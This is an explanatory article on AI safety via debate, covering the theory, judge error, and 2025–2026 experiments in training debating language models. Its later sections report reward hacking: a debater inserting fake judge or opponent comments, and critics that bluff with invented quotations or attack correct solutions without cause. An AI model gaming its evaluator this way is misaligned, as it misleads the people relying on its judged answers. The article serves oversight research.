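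Another reader asked which claims lack stable arguments, and Barnes named those whose arguments need every step to be correct. She understood the 2025 definition to require that the error about a claim be smaller than the largest error about its parts. The correction changes this requirement by allowing ρ to be larger than 1. An argument with three essential steps has a ρ of 3 and may be acceptable, but one with 1,000 essential steps remains a problem.

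Pfau proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments exist outside formal problems. The debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses a certain other theorem, and only they see the proof, not the judge. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the debaters have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. Pfau noted that it's unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

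### An attempt to train it

The first attempt to train language models on the whole protocol failed. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct. The prover and estimator started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge, deciding each final claim by a majority vote over several checks.

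Guan and Hou followed the order in the theorem, with the prover as leader. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth, for up to 100 batches. They trained the estimator to minimize its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the correct answer. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers.

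Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behavior barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. The largest took four days to train for 120 iterations.

A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model helps explain the failure. The prover's first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the next one had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it had access to the passage.

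These debates didn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Completeness assumes a prover who can split a question in a stable way and answer every subclaim, but this prover often couldn't write a relevant subclaim. Soundness assumes an estimator who has adapted well to the prover, and this one had hardly adapted at all. The theorem also analyzes a zero-sum game, in which the estimator loses exactly what the prover gains, whereas this estimator was trained on a separate target, the Brier score. A well-calibrated estimator would still be a good opponent.

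Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the theory. They attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and how models learn, and say small scale doesn't fully explain it. The evidence for this mismatch is weak, because they tested only small models on shallow debates and the judge's noisy labels gave both sides a poor signal to learn from. In their abstract, they also describe agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but their prover barely changed, so it hadn't learned to exploit anything. They included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't test whether the protocol resists obfuscation.

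The failure does matter for getting from the theorem to a trained system. The proof constructs Bob with access to the correct answers, while a real estimator has to learn from whatever labels the judge provides. Guan and Hou recommend first making those labels reliable, then training the estimator alone on well-formed subclaims until its probabilities are accurate. They would next train the prover against that fixed estimator, and train the two together only if this worked.

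## Optimal play against a judge who makes mistakes

Guan and Hou's small models barely learned to debate. Better debaters would avoid that failure, but they would also predict more accurately which false statements the judge will accept. At optimal play, how often a dishonest debater wins this way depends on how many statements it can choose from and on what the honest debater can say in reply.

### Choosing from a hundred false claims

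Suppose Alice is lying and has the last word, and each false closing claim she could make has an independent 1% chance of fooling the judge. The judge would be right 99% of the time if the claim were picked at random, but Alice picks it. If she can predict the judge's reactions, she can find a claim that works whenever there is one. With 100 claims to choose from, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 claims, it is about 99%.

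Suppose Bob can now choose from 50 possible replies, each with an independent 10% chance of correcting a fooled judge. The chance that all 50 would fail is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Alice now needs a claim that would still fool the judge after any of these replies, and only about one claim in 19,000 would.

The last row of the table changes one assumption. Half of the judge's mistakes now come from firm beliefs that no reply can shift.

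| How the debate ends | Alice wins with 100 claims to choose from | Alice wins with 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob can't reply | 63% | 99% |
| Bob picks the best of 50 replies | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Bob picks the best of 50 replies, but half of the mistakes are firm beliefs | 40% | 92% |

Bob does well in the second row because he can search for a good reply just as Alice searches for a good lie. He does badly in the third row because Alice can choose a lie that relies on one of the firm beliefs.

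Real judges' mistakes are rarely independent. If all of Alice's claims relied on the same false belief, and the judge had a 1% chance of holding it, her chance of winning without a reply would be 1% however many claims she had. But she would win every time against a judge who held that belief.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same effect in research by AI agents. Optimization pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, so a reviewer's record of catching ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to how well they will catch the agents' mistakes.

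### Digits seen through a few pixels

In 2018 Irving and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to measuring the game value under a flawed judge. It used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and worked like this:

1. Both debaters see the image. The judge doesn't.
2. One debater names the correct digit and the other names a wrong one.
3. They take turns revealing one non-blank pixel each, up to a total of four or six.
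4. The judge sees only those pixels and decides which of the two digits fits them better.

Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognize digits from randomly chosen non-blank pixels, then kept it fixed as the judge. Training it alongside the debaters would have required knowing the right answers during the game, and debate is meant for cases where nobody knows them. The debaters needed no training because they chose each move with a tree search that tried 10,000 continuations, which was enough to find nearly optimal play.

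| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate, liar not committed to a digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column already accounts for a liar who searches for the judge's mistakes. For each image, the experiment ran a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won the image if any of the nine succeeded. Picking the best of nine noisy results favors the liar, so Irving and colleagues averaged three runs for each lie. Without the averaging, the figures were 83.8% and 87.7%.

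A liar who commits to a digit first has to defend it whatever the honest debater shows. Without that commitment, the judge chooses among all ten digits, and any wrong choice counts as a win for the liar. The liar can then start by making the image look like an 8 and switch to a 3 if the honest debater reveals a pixel that doesn't fit an 8. Cross-examination can impose a similar commitment on words by stopping Alice from changing what "the iceberg's displacement" means.

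Even with commitment, the liar won on 11.1% of images with six pixels. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly widely over the digits, but the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. 5s were particularly easy to pass off as 8s, and 4s as 9s.

Irving and colleagues think the rules probably caused this. An 8 has ink nearly everywhere a 5 does, so the inked pixels of a 5 are consistent with an 8. The honest debater could refute the lie with a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules let debaters show only non-blank pixels. The liar found the judge's mistakes that no permitted reply could correct, as Alice does in the last row of the first table.

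The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels. A 2026 version also compared debate with consultancy, in which a single agent names an answer and shows the evidence that best supports it. The judge saw 4 of an image's 36 square cells, so there were 58,905 possible selections. The images came from three collections, showing digits, clothing or everyday objects, and each collection had two versions.

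Against a fixed judge, the consultant's accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points across the six sets of images as it searched harder for persuasive cells. Debate's accuracy ended between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above its starting level, so the opponent prevented most of the decline. However, debate was never more than about three points better than averaging the judge's opinions over every possible selection of cells. The opponent seems mainly to have kept the first agent away from rare, misleading selections, without adding much information of its own.

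The researchers also trained judges on the agents' selections, using the correct labels. These judges learned to accept the agent's stated answer most of the time while still penalizing some lies, and no form of debate clearly beat consultancy. This may be partly because the judge in this task lacks evidence, whereas the complexity theorems concern a judge who lacks computing power. Image debates contain no arguments that could save the judge computation.

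### When revealing facts is enough

The digit game inspired feature debate, the main model in Kovařík and Carey's paper. The world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question is some quantity that depends on them. Both debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer, then reveals one feature per round for *N* rounds. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

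The judge in this model starts with correct probabilities and updates them correctly, except that the judge treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them to be persuasive. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about features, because an opponent could point to the lie and the judge could check it.

The debate reaches the correct answer if that answer depends on no more than *N* features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. But if it depends on even one more, the outcome can be as wrong as possible.

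For example, suppose a vault opens only if ten locks are open, and all ten are. The judge gives each lock a 1% chance of being open. In nine rounds, the honest debater can show the judge nine open locks, but the judge will still give the tenth lock, and therefore the vault, a 1% chance of opening. The opponent can spend all nine rounds on facts unrelated to the locks. The best answer for both debaters is therefore 1%, even though the vault will open.

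If the judge's probabilities are right, ten open locks are so rare that this hardly matters. But if the judge is mistaken and each lock is really open 99% of the time, all ten are open about 90% of the time, and the debate usually gives the wrong answer. Kovařík and Carey warn that their worst cases might become normal with a biased judge, and they leave open how well debate works as the judge gets further from the ideal. In this example, a tenth round would fix the problem, because the judge could see every lock and wouldn't need to guess.

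Other questions stay unsettled until the last fact is revealed. Suppose the debate is about whether an odd number of ten switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. Until the judge has seen all ten, the chance that the number is odd remains 50%. Either debater can keep it there for nine rounds by not showing any switches, so both do best to answer 50%, which is always wrong by 50 percentage points.

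The judge's opinion can also swing back and forth. Suppose the judge thinks that each switch has only a 1% chance of being on, but all ten are on. Before the debate, the judge gives "odd" a 9% chance. This jumps to 92% when the first switch is revealed and drops to 7% when the second is. The judge never expects another switch to be on, so each reveal reverses the judge's opinion, and whoever speaks last can decide the result.

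Two tests can detect this. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points in a debate. If each new statement still reverses that opinion near the end, debate isn't working. Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order of the speakers. If that moves the judge's final estimate from 10% to 90% under optimal play, at least one of the two estimates must be wrong by at least 40 percentage points. The vault debate would pass both tests, though, because the judge's estimate never rises above 1% in either order.

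A dishonest debater can also stall. In the vacation debate, Alice's passport objection raises an unlikely problem, and the expedited service is an equally unlikely solution. The two cancel out, but Bob has to use a turn to mention the service. If each objection took three turns to answer, four objections would use up a ten-round debate before Bob had answered them all, and the judge would have to decide with a problem unresolved. Kovařík and Carey suggest holding a separate debate about whether someone is arguing unfairly, but that might be even harder to judge than the original question.

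Debate works better when each fact is independent evidence. The judge can then multiply the odds for each fact, and the order of the speakers makes no difference. Suppose the judge starts out thinking a hotel is equally likely to be good or bad. Alice has three facts in its favor, which multiply the odds that it is good by 8, 2 and 2. Bob has three facts against it, each of which divides the odds by 4. Both do best to start with their strongest fact.

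| Rounds | Alice's evidence | Bob's evidence | Odds that the hotel is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 8 × 2 = 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 1 to 2 |

After one round of debate, the judge favors the hotel, even though the full evidence is against it. A judge who makes no mistakes can still reach the wrong conclusion by stopping too soon. Because the debaters present their strongest facts first, the judge can work out a limit on how much each remaining fact could matter. After two rounds, each further fact from Alice can at most double the odds, and each further fact from Bob can at most divide them by four.

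When later features matter much less than earlier ones, debate also gives the judge a nearly correct answer long before every feature has been revealed in full. Kovařík and Carey study a version in which each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature has at most half as much influence as the one before it. After 100 rounds, the error is at most about a thousandth of the greatest possible difference between answers.

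In most of these cases, the judge's problem is impatience, and a longer debate would fix it, but it wouldn't help a judge who sees all the evidence and misunderstands it.

### Mistakes that people share

Random mistakes are fairly easy to deal with by asking more people. If each person has an independent 20% chance of answering a question wrongly, a majority of 25 people will be wrong only about 0.04% of the time. But if 80% of people get a question wrong, a majority of 25 will be wrong 99.96% of the time, and asking more people makes a wrong majority even more likely. Irving calls such errors systematic. The only way around a systematic error is to reach the conclusion through other questions that people answer correctly.

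Irving's 2025 proposal assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones. It then lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, overrule some of the human answers:

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions as unreliable. It may mark no more than a fraction ε of all questions.
2. Whenever the debate depends on a person's answer to a marked question, Bob can replace that answer with any other.
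3. Alice has to win the debate anyway.

If Alice's claim is false, Bob can mark exactly the questions that people get wrong and supply the right answers, so the debate runs as if people made no mistakes. If her claim is true, a dishonest Bob can replace right answers with wrong ones, so she needs an argument that still works despite those changes. According to Irving, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument can withstand errors on a fraction ε of the questions.

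The proposal protects against false claims by rejecting some true ones, much as prover-estimator debate does. The 1,000-clause contract would fail, because Bob could mark the question about clauses 112 and 840 and say they conflict. A conclusion with several independent lines of support is more likely to be accepted.

One commenter doubted that even this would be enough. Suppose the debate is about whether a certain computer program ever stops running, and an oracle can answer such questions for any program. The questions that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. Bob could mark every one of them, and Alice would then have to prove the answer unaided. The example assumes that Bob picks his rule after hearing the question, as he does in the version Irving describes.

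The value of ε also depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about only one in 1,000 of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could learn to ask mostly the ones they get wrong. Developers can record which questions the debaters ask, but they still have to assume how often people answer those questions correctly.

Bob's rule would be far too large to write down, so Irving borrows a method from cross-examination. Developers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question comes up, they ask Cliff whether to mark it, then reset him so that his answers can't depend on earlier questions. They also test him on a random sample of questions to enforce the limit. If ε is 1%, Cliff should mark about 10 questions in 1,000, so he would clearly be exceeding the limit if he marked 50.

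This requires Cliff to work out in advance which human answers could be wrong, which may be very hard. Irving considered building Cliff's rule gradually during the debate but didn't know how, because separate branches of an argument can depend on the same question.

Another reader asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many important questions have no known answers. The reply suggested that developers could compare ordinary answers with those of larger expert teams who have more time, if they know which questions to sample. Or they could raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little. The second option shows how much error the method can tolerate, but not whether people make fewer errors than that.

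### Defending the human input in a safety case

Buhl and colleagues face the same difficulty in their safety argument for a debate-trained research system. A model that imitates people judges most of the debates, so they need to claim that there are limits to both how far human judgment systematically departs from reality and how far the model departs from human judgment. These errors can add up, so if people are wrong about 2% of questions and the model disagrees with people on 3%, the model could be wrong about up to 5%.

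Buhl and colleagues suggest supporting the claim about people with trial debates. In mathematics, a developer could compare the judges' verdicts with known answers. In subjects without known answers, the developer could check whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether judges fall for known biases. Buhl and colleagues also list the weak points of this evidence:

- People who judge mathematics well may not judge other subjects well.
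- The judges may have biases that nobody has discovered.
- Nobody knows how low the error rate needs to be.

It also follows from the opening calculation that a judge's record in trial debates is reassuring only if the debaters in those trials are as good at finding mistakes as the system being trained. Buhl and colleagues state their assumption about the questions the judges will actually face, as the argument requires, but those questions will change as the debaters improve.

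For the claim about the imitating model, their main worry is that the model might deliberately misreport what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the system it is judging. But the model doesn't need to be smarter than people, so a developer could choose a fairly weak one and run tests to show that it isn't capable of such deception.

The safety case can hold even if some errors remain, because it covers work in which serious harm would require many bad actions. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each undetected error does as much harm as possible, since a scheming system might misbehave exactly where the judge can't tell. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They hope to improve that input by giving judges better tools, choosing the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block claims that people tend to misjudge.

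### Belief bias and the hope of a threshold

Belief bias is a systematic error that an optimal debater would try to exploit. In 2018 Irving and colleagues considered a debate in which Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob can follow only one line of argument against it, which may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Bob can also try to reduce the judge's bias, so optimal play favors honesty here only if belief bias is easier to reduce than to increase.

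The psychological studies that Irving and colleagues cite suggest that belief bias varies between people and situations. Stanovich and West found in 1997 that people's cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted their bias. People can also do better on science tests when asked about knowledge instead of belief. Two studies found that time pressure affects belief bias, but another found that it doesn't. These findings give some reason to select judges and instruct them carefully, but they don't show that the selected judges would be good enough for debate.

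A small extension of the opening calculation shows how debate could work once the judge's ability passes some threshold, as Irving and colleagues hoped. In this version, Bob chooses one of 50 replies, and then Alice, who is lying, chooses one of 500 closing claims. Each combination of reply and claim has the same independent chance of fooling the judge. Alice wins only if, for every reply Bob could choose, she has at least one closing claim that fools the judge.

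| Judge's error rate for each combination | Chance that Alice wins |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 72% |
| 2% | 99.8% |

A small improvement in the judge's accuracy changes the result almost completely. But how accurate the judge must be also depends on the debaters, so a judge who is good enough for today's debaters may not be good enough for stronger ones. If Alice learns to think of 1,000 closing claims, she wins 72% of the time even with the judge who has a 0.5% error rate. If the number of replies Bob can think of also doubles, to 100, she still wins about half the time.

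Researchers have studied when debate helps weaker AI judges, for example in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). But *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that uncertainties about human reasoning need experiments on people. Several such experiments have now shown that debate can change mistaken beliefs, but that the judges remain far from reliable.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. About half started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each person chose between two more specific statements, read arguments by two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single AI adviser, accuracy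 went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast in an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19. Among people with mainstream beliefs, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after they heard a single adviser.

Carro and colleagues also tested the 2018 suggestion of using several judges. With a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident judges were given more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate added nothing. Judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they gave only 28% of the verdicts. Even with these gains, the judges still made many mistakes, given that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

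People can also become more confident in an answer without becoming more accurate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people an AI system's answers to questions about law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. People trusted the answers more after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In a preliminary experiment, people who could chat with an AI system and read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. The system alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done about as well by always accepting its answer. That experiment included no rebuttals, so it is only weak evidence about longer debates.

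In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one side tries to exploit the judge. They had AI systems debate who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or anchoring (the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first). They kept a rewrite only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges toward that side and changed none away from it. Among 369 people, the rewrites shifted verdicts toward the side with the rewritten arguments by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They helped that side whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The experiment was too small to establish the effect of any one technique.

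Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so nobody pointed out the fallacies or explained the jargon. This makes their result closer to the first row of the opening table than to the rows where Bob can reply, and an opponent who responded to the tricks might have reduced the effect. But selecting rewrites was a very light search compared with training, and the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment didn't train against their judges at all. Neither result is a game value for human judges. To find a threshold, researchers would have to strengthen the debaters while keeping the judges and questions the same, and see whether the judges' accuracy kept rising or began to fall.

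## Training language models to win debates

Developers who train debaters against a fixed judge can see whether its verdicts become more or less accurate as the debaters improve. They can also check whether the debaters' opening answers get better, which matters more in practice because only those answers are used after training. Experiments in 2026 showed that the answers can improve while the verdicts get worse.

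### Experiments before 2026

Early experiments with language models mostly assigned each debater a side. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debates between skilled people helped judges answer questions about a story they hadn't read, but that debates between GPT-4 models did not. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that more persuasive AI debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while a more persuasive adviser arguing alone had the opposite effect. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael noted that the AI judge in Khan's study was too easy to exploit, since it believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. None of these three studies trained its debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael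 (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, by having it debate copies of itself about stories hidden from the judge. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, while training a lone adviser brought no such gain.

Assigning sides forces one debater to defend a wrong answer, which the 2018 rules avoid. Assigned sides also prevent training from improving the answers, because the debaters don't choose them. These studies therefore tested whether debate helps a judge, but not whether it teaches a model to answer correctly.

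### A stronger debater and a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a debater that could choose its own answer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a model on an AI judge's scores. The main weakness of RLAIF is reward hacking, where the model raises its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes without getting better at the task.

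The debates were about competition mathematics and went like this:

1. Alice reads a problem, reasons in private and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the fraction of votes in her favor, and Bob's is the rest.

A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both debating roles and learned from both. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The debater model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

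For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice without Bob, and trained her with the true answers as the reward. In the other runs, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between the first and last rows, or 45%. The researchers put the probability that debate really had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several answers to the same problem as independent evidence. The figures come from four runs with debate, three with the judge alone and one with the true answers.

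After Alice's accuracy peaked, it fell with the judge alone, even as her reward kept rising, but stayed close to the peak with debate. This difference is more important than the one between the peaks, which understates the practical benefit of debate, because a developer who needs an AI judge usually doesn't have the true answers needed to stop training at the best moment.

### Measuring the judge's reliability

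The percentage of correct verdicts can be a misleading measure of a judge. If 70% of Alice's answers are right, a judge who accepts everything is correct 70% of the time. The researchers instead used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. It is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

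where TP is the number of right answers accepted, TN the number of wrong answers rejected, FP the number of wrong answers accepted, and FN the number of right answers rejected.

Here is an invented example with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 65 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 80% | 0.49 |
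| After hacking | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 72% | 0.20 |

The percentage of correct verdicts falls by only 8 points, but the coefficient falls by more than half because the judge now barely distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

The coefficient fell steadily when Alice trained without Bob. She learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or an opponent. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. She also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

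The coefficient stayed stable for much longer with Bob in the debate, and Alice did not develop the same tricks. Other ways of helping the judge failed. Asking Alice to write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better sped up the hacking, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

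Bob reads Alice's solution before he writes, so he can choose the objection most likely to persuade the judge against it. In the version with one critique, he also has the last word. In the preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob dominated with long critiques and Alice's accuracy collapsed.

The researchers therefore tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further a debater went over. The limits applied to critiques and rebuttals, but not to Alice's solution or to either debater's private reasoning. All three limits gave similar results, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game.

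Even with a limit, Bob was not an honest critic. Some of his critiques convinced the judge by pointing out steps that Alice had skipped. Others quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. The researchers had instructed him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded because the reward for winning had overridden the instruction.

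In a companion post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers compare Bob's role to that of a defense attorney who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. They don't mind if Bob lies, because they keep only Alice's first answer. But they admit that Bob's bold type, capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws look like judge hacking.

### Weakening the judge further

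The researchers also tested a weaker version of the judge, with its private reasoning turned off and its replies limited to fewer than fifty words. This version could hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely more on the debate.

This judge's verdicts were least reliable when it was given only Alice's solution, more reliable when Bob's critique was added, and most reliable when Alice could reply to the critique. With the reply, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and a single critique. The reply did not help the normal judge, probably because its verdicts were already stable.

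This is consistent with the hope that a longer debate can make up for a weaker judge, but the arguments were poor. When Alice could not reply, Bob relied mainly on bluffs, such as made-up quotations from her solution, and the judge often believed him. When she could reply, she answered with bold type, capital letters and accusations of her own. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in those debates, for reasons the researchers don't fully understand.

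### A critic that always objects

An experiment from July 2026 found much worse judge hacking with a similar setup. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, and the judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from an older mathematics collection called MATH. In the longer version of the debate, Alice proposed a solution, Bob criticized it, Alice replied, and Bob spoke last.

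Alice's accuracy rose during training. With the weaker judge, it ended up between the accuracy of a lone adviser and the accuracy from training with true answers as the reward, as the researchers had expected. But the judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

Bob had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, calling it incomplete or inadequate without identifying a real mistake. In the longer debates, he sometimes agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in his closing statement, when Alice could no longer reply. The researchers blame the rules, which gave Bob no reward for being honest about a correct solution and let him speak last. They suggest penalizing him when Alice can show that an objection is empty, or having both debaters write their final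 statements at the same time.

Another way to discourage empty objections is to check them. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic names something specific that an answer is likely to get wrong, such as a test that a program will fail. An external validator checks this, and the critic earns a reward only if the answer does fail. This works only where such a validator exists, and no program can check objections to, for example, a choice between Bali and Alaska.

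The DeepMind researchers emphasize that debate reduced hacking, while hacking got worse in the July experiment. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* identifies the difficulty of the problems as a key difference. The July experiment's Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge the solutions well, so it had little left to learn. The paper suggests that this is why the July researchers artificially weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text). The DeepMind model had harder problems and more room to improve.

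The word limits probably matter too. Without them, the critic also dominated in DeepMind's preliminary runs, so the two experiments differ only in whether Alice could keep improving despite this. The July result for Alice is also less certain, since the plotted runs used a single random seed and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than the lone adviser's. When they used the stronger Qwen model as the judge, debate had no clear advantage.

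### Good answers from a bad judge

Alice can improve even while the judge gets worse because training compares several of her attempts at the same problem. It reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average, even if that average is very low. For example, she can still improve if half of her attempts are right and Bob's attacks gradually make the judge harsher.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | Advantage of a right answer |
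|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Bob learns to bluster | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60 points |
| Afterward | 20% | 5% | 57.5% | 15 points |

The second judge's verdict is weak evidence of whether a particular solution is right. But right answers still get more reward than wrong ones, so training pushes Alice toward right answers, though more weakly.

Alice's tricks do more damage than Bob's. If the judge accepts 90% of her plain, correct solutions and 95% of her wrong solutions that impersonate the judge, training will favor the impersonation. Bob's bluster can also stop her from improving if it always works, because right and wrong answers then both get no reward. This may be why accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's preliminary runs.

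These results complicate the idea that the game value is the answer the judge endorses at optimal play. If the critic can always win, the judge endorses no answer, correct or not. Alice's opening answer can still be right, because a correct solution may be slightly harder to attack. Her answer may therefore be closer to the idealized verdict than the judge's actual verdict is, but only if the judge still responds a little to correctness after the debaters are trained.

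### Does the critic need to learn?

Training runs are expensive, and changing several things at once makes it hard to see which helped. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many arguments and selecting the ones that worked best. This method, called best-of-N selection, let the group strengthen each debater separately.

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each solution. In the longer version, it also writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
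2. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, reads each exchange and gives a probability that the solution is right.
3. To strengthen Bob, the researchers take, say, ten critiques of a solution at random and keep the one that lowers this probability the most.
4. To strengthen Alice, they take several solutions at random and keep the one with the highest probability after Bob's critique.

This required about 52,500 calls to the debater model per problem and cost roughly $500. The main experiments used 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, which Sonnet could solve sometimes but not reliably.

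On the programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest without a critique lowered Alice's accuracy. Adding a critic, without selecting among its critiques, prevented this drop. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. On the proofs, letting Alice think longer worked better than debate.

Alice's accuracy was the same, within the margin of error, whether Bob gave an ordinary critique or the most damaging of ten. This is an awkward result for debate, which relies on the opponent to search hard for flaws.

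The results varied by problem. A stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, usually by finding an input on which the program failed. In one problem, a token moves at random along the branches of a tree, and the program has to compute the expected number of moves until the token has visited every point. Alice guessed a formula that fitted the one example in the problem. A weak critic tested the formula on a tree with a center point and two neighbors, got 6 moves, and wrongly concluded that it worked there. The strongest critic noticed that the formula failed on that tree, and the judge gave Alice's solution no chance of being right.

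The judge correctly rejected Alice's formula, but the winning critique gave the true answer as 4, when it is 5. The first move reaches one neighbor and the second returns to the center. From there, each attempt to reach the other neighbor has a half chance of success, and a failed attempt takes two moves, so the rest of the trip takes 3 moves on average. A judge who checked every line would also have rejected the formula, but would have noticed that the critic had miscounted.

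The researchers leave open the possibility that training the critic helps. Their estimates became noisier as they selected more strongly, so they could have missed a small benefit. The problems may also have been too easy, or Alice may not have been strong enough to exploit an ordinary critic. An analysis in a follow-up comment on the post found that averaging the judge's opinion over many critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique helped very little, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

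In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, debate with a fixed critic that didn't learn alongside Alice did about as well as the judge alone, or worse. This may be because training can make a rare trick common. If Alice produces a trick in one solution out of 1,000, a set of ten solutions has only a 1% chance of containing it. But training can reinforce the trick whenever it appears until she uses it almost every time, as happened with the impersonation, and a fixed critic can't adapt.

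Best-of-N selection also treats each problem separately, so it can't show whether a trick learned on one problem works on others. DeepMind's results suggest many do. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suspect a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem may need different mathematics.

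### How capable the judge must be

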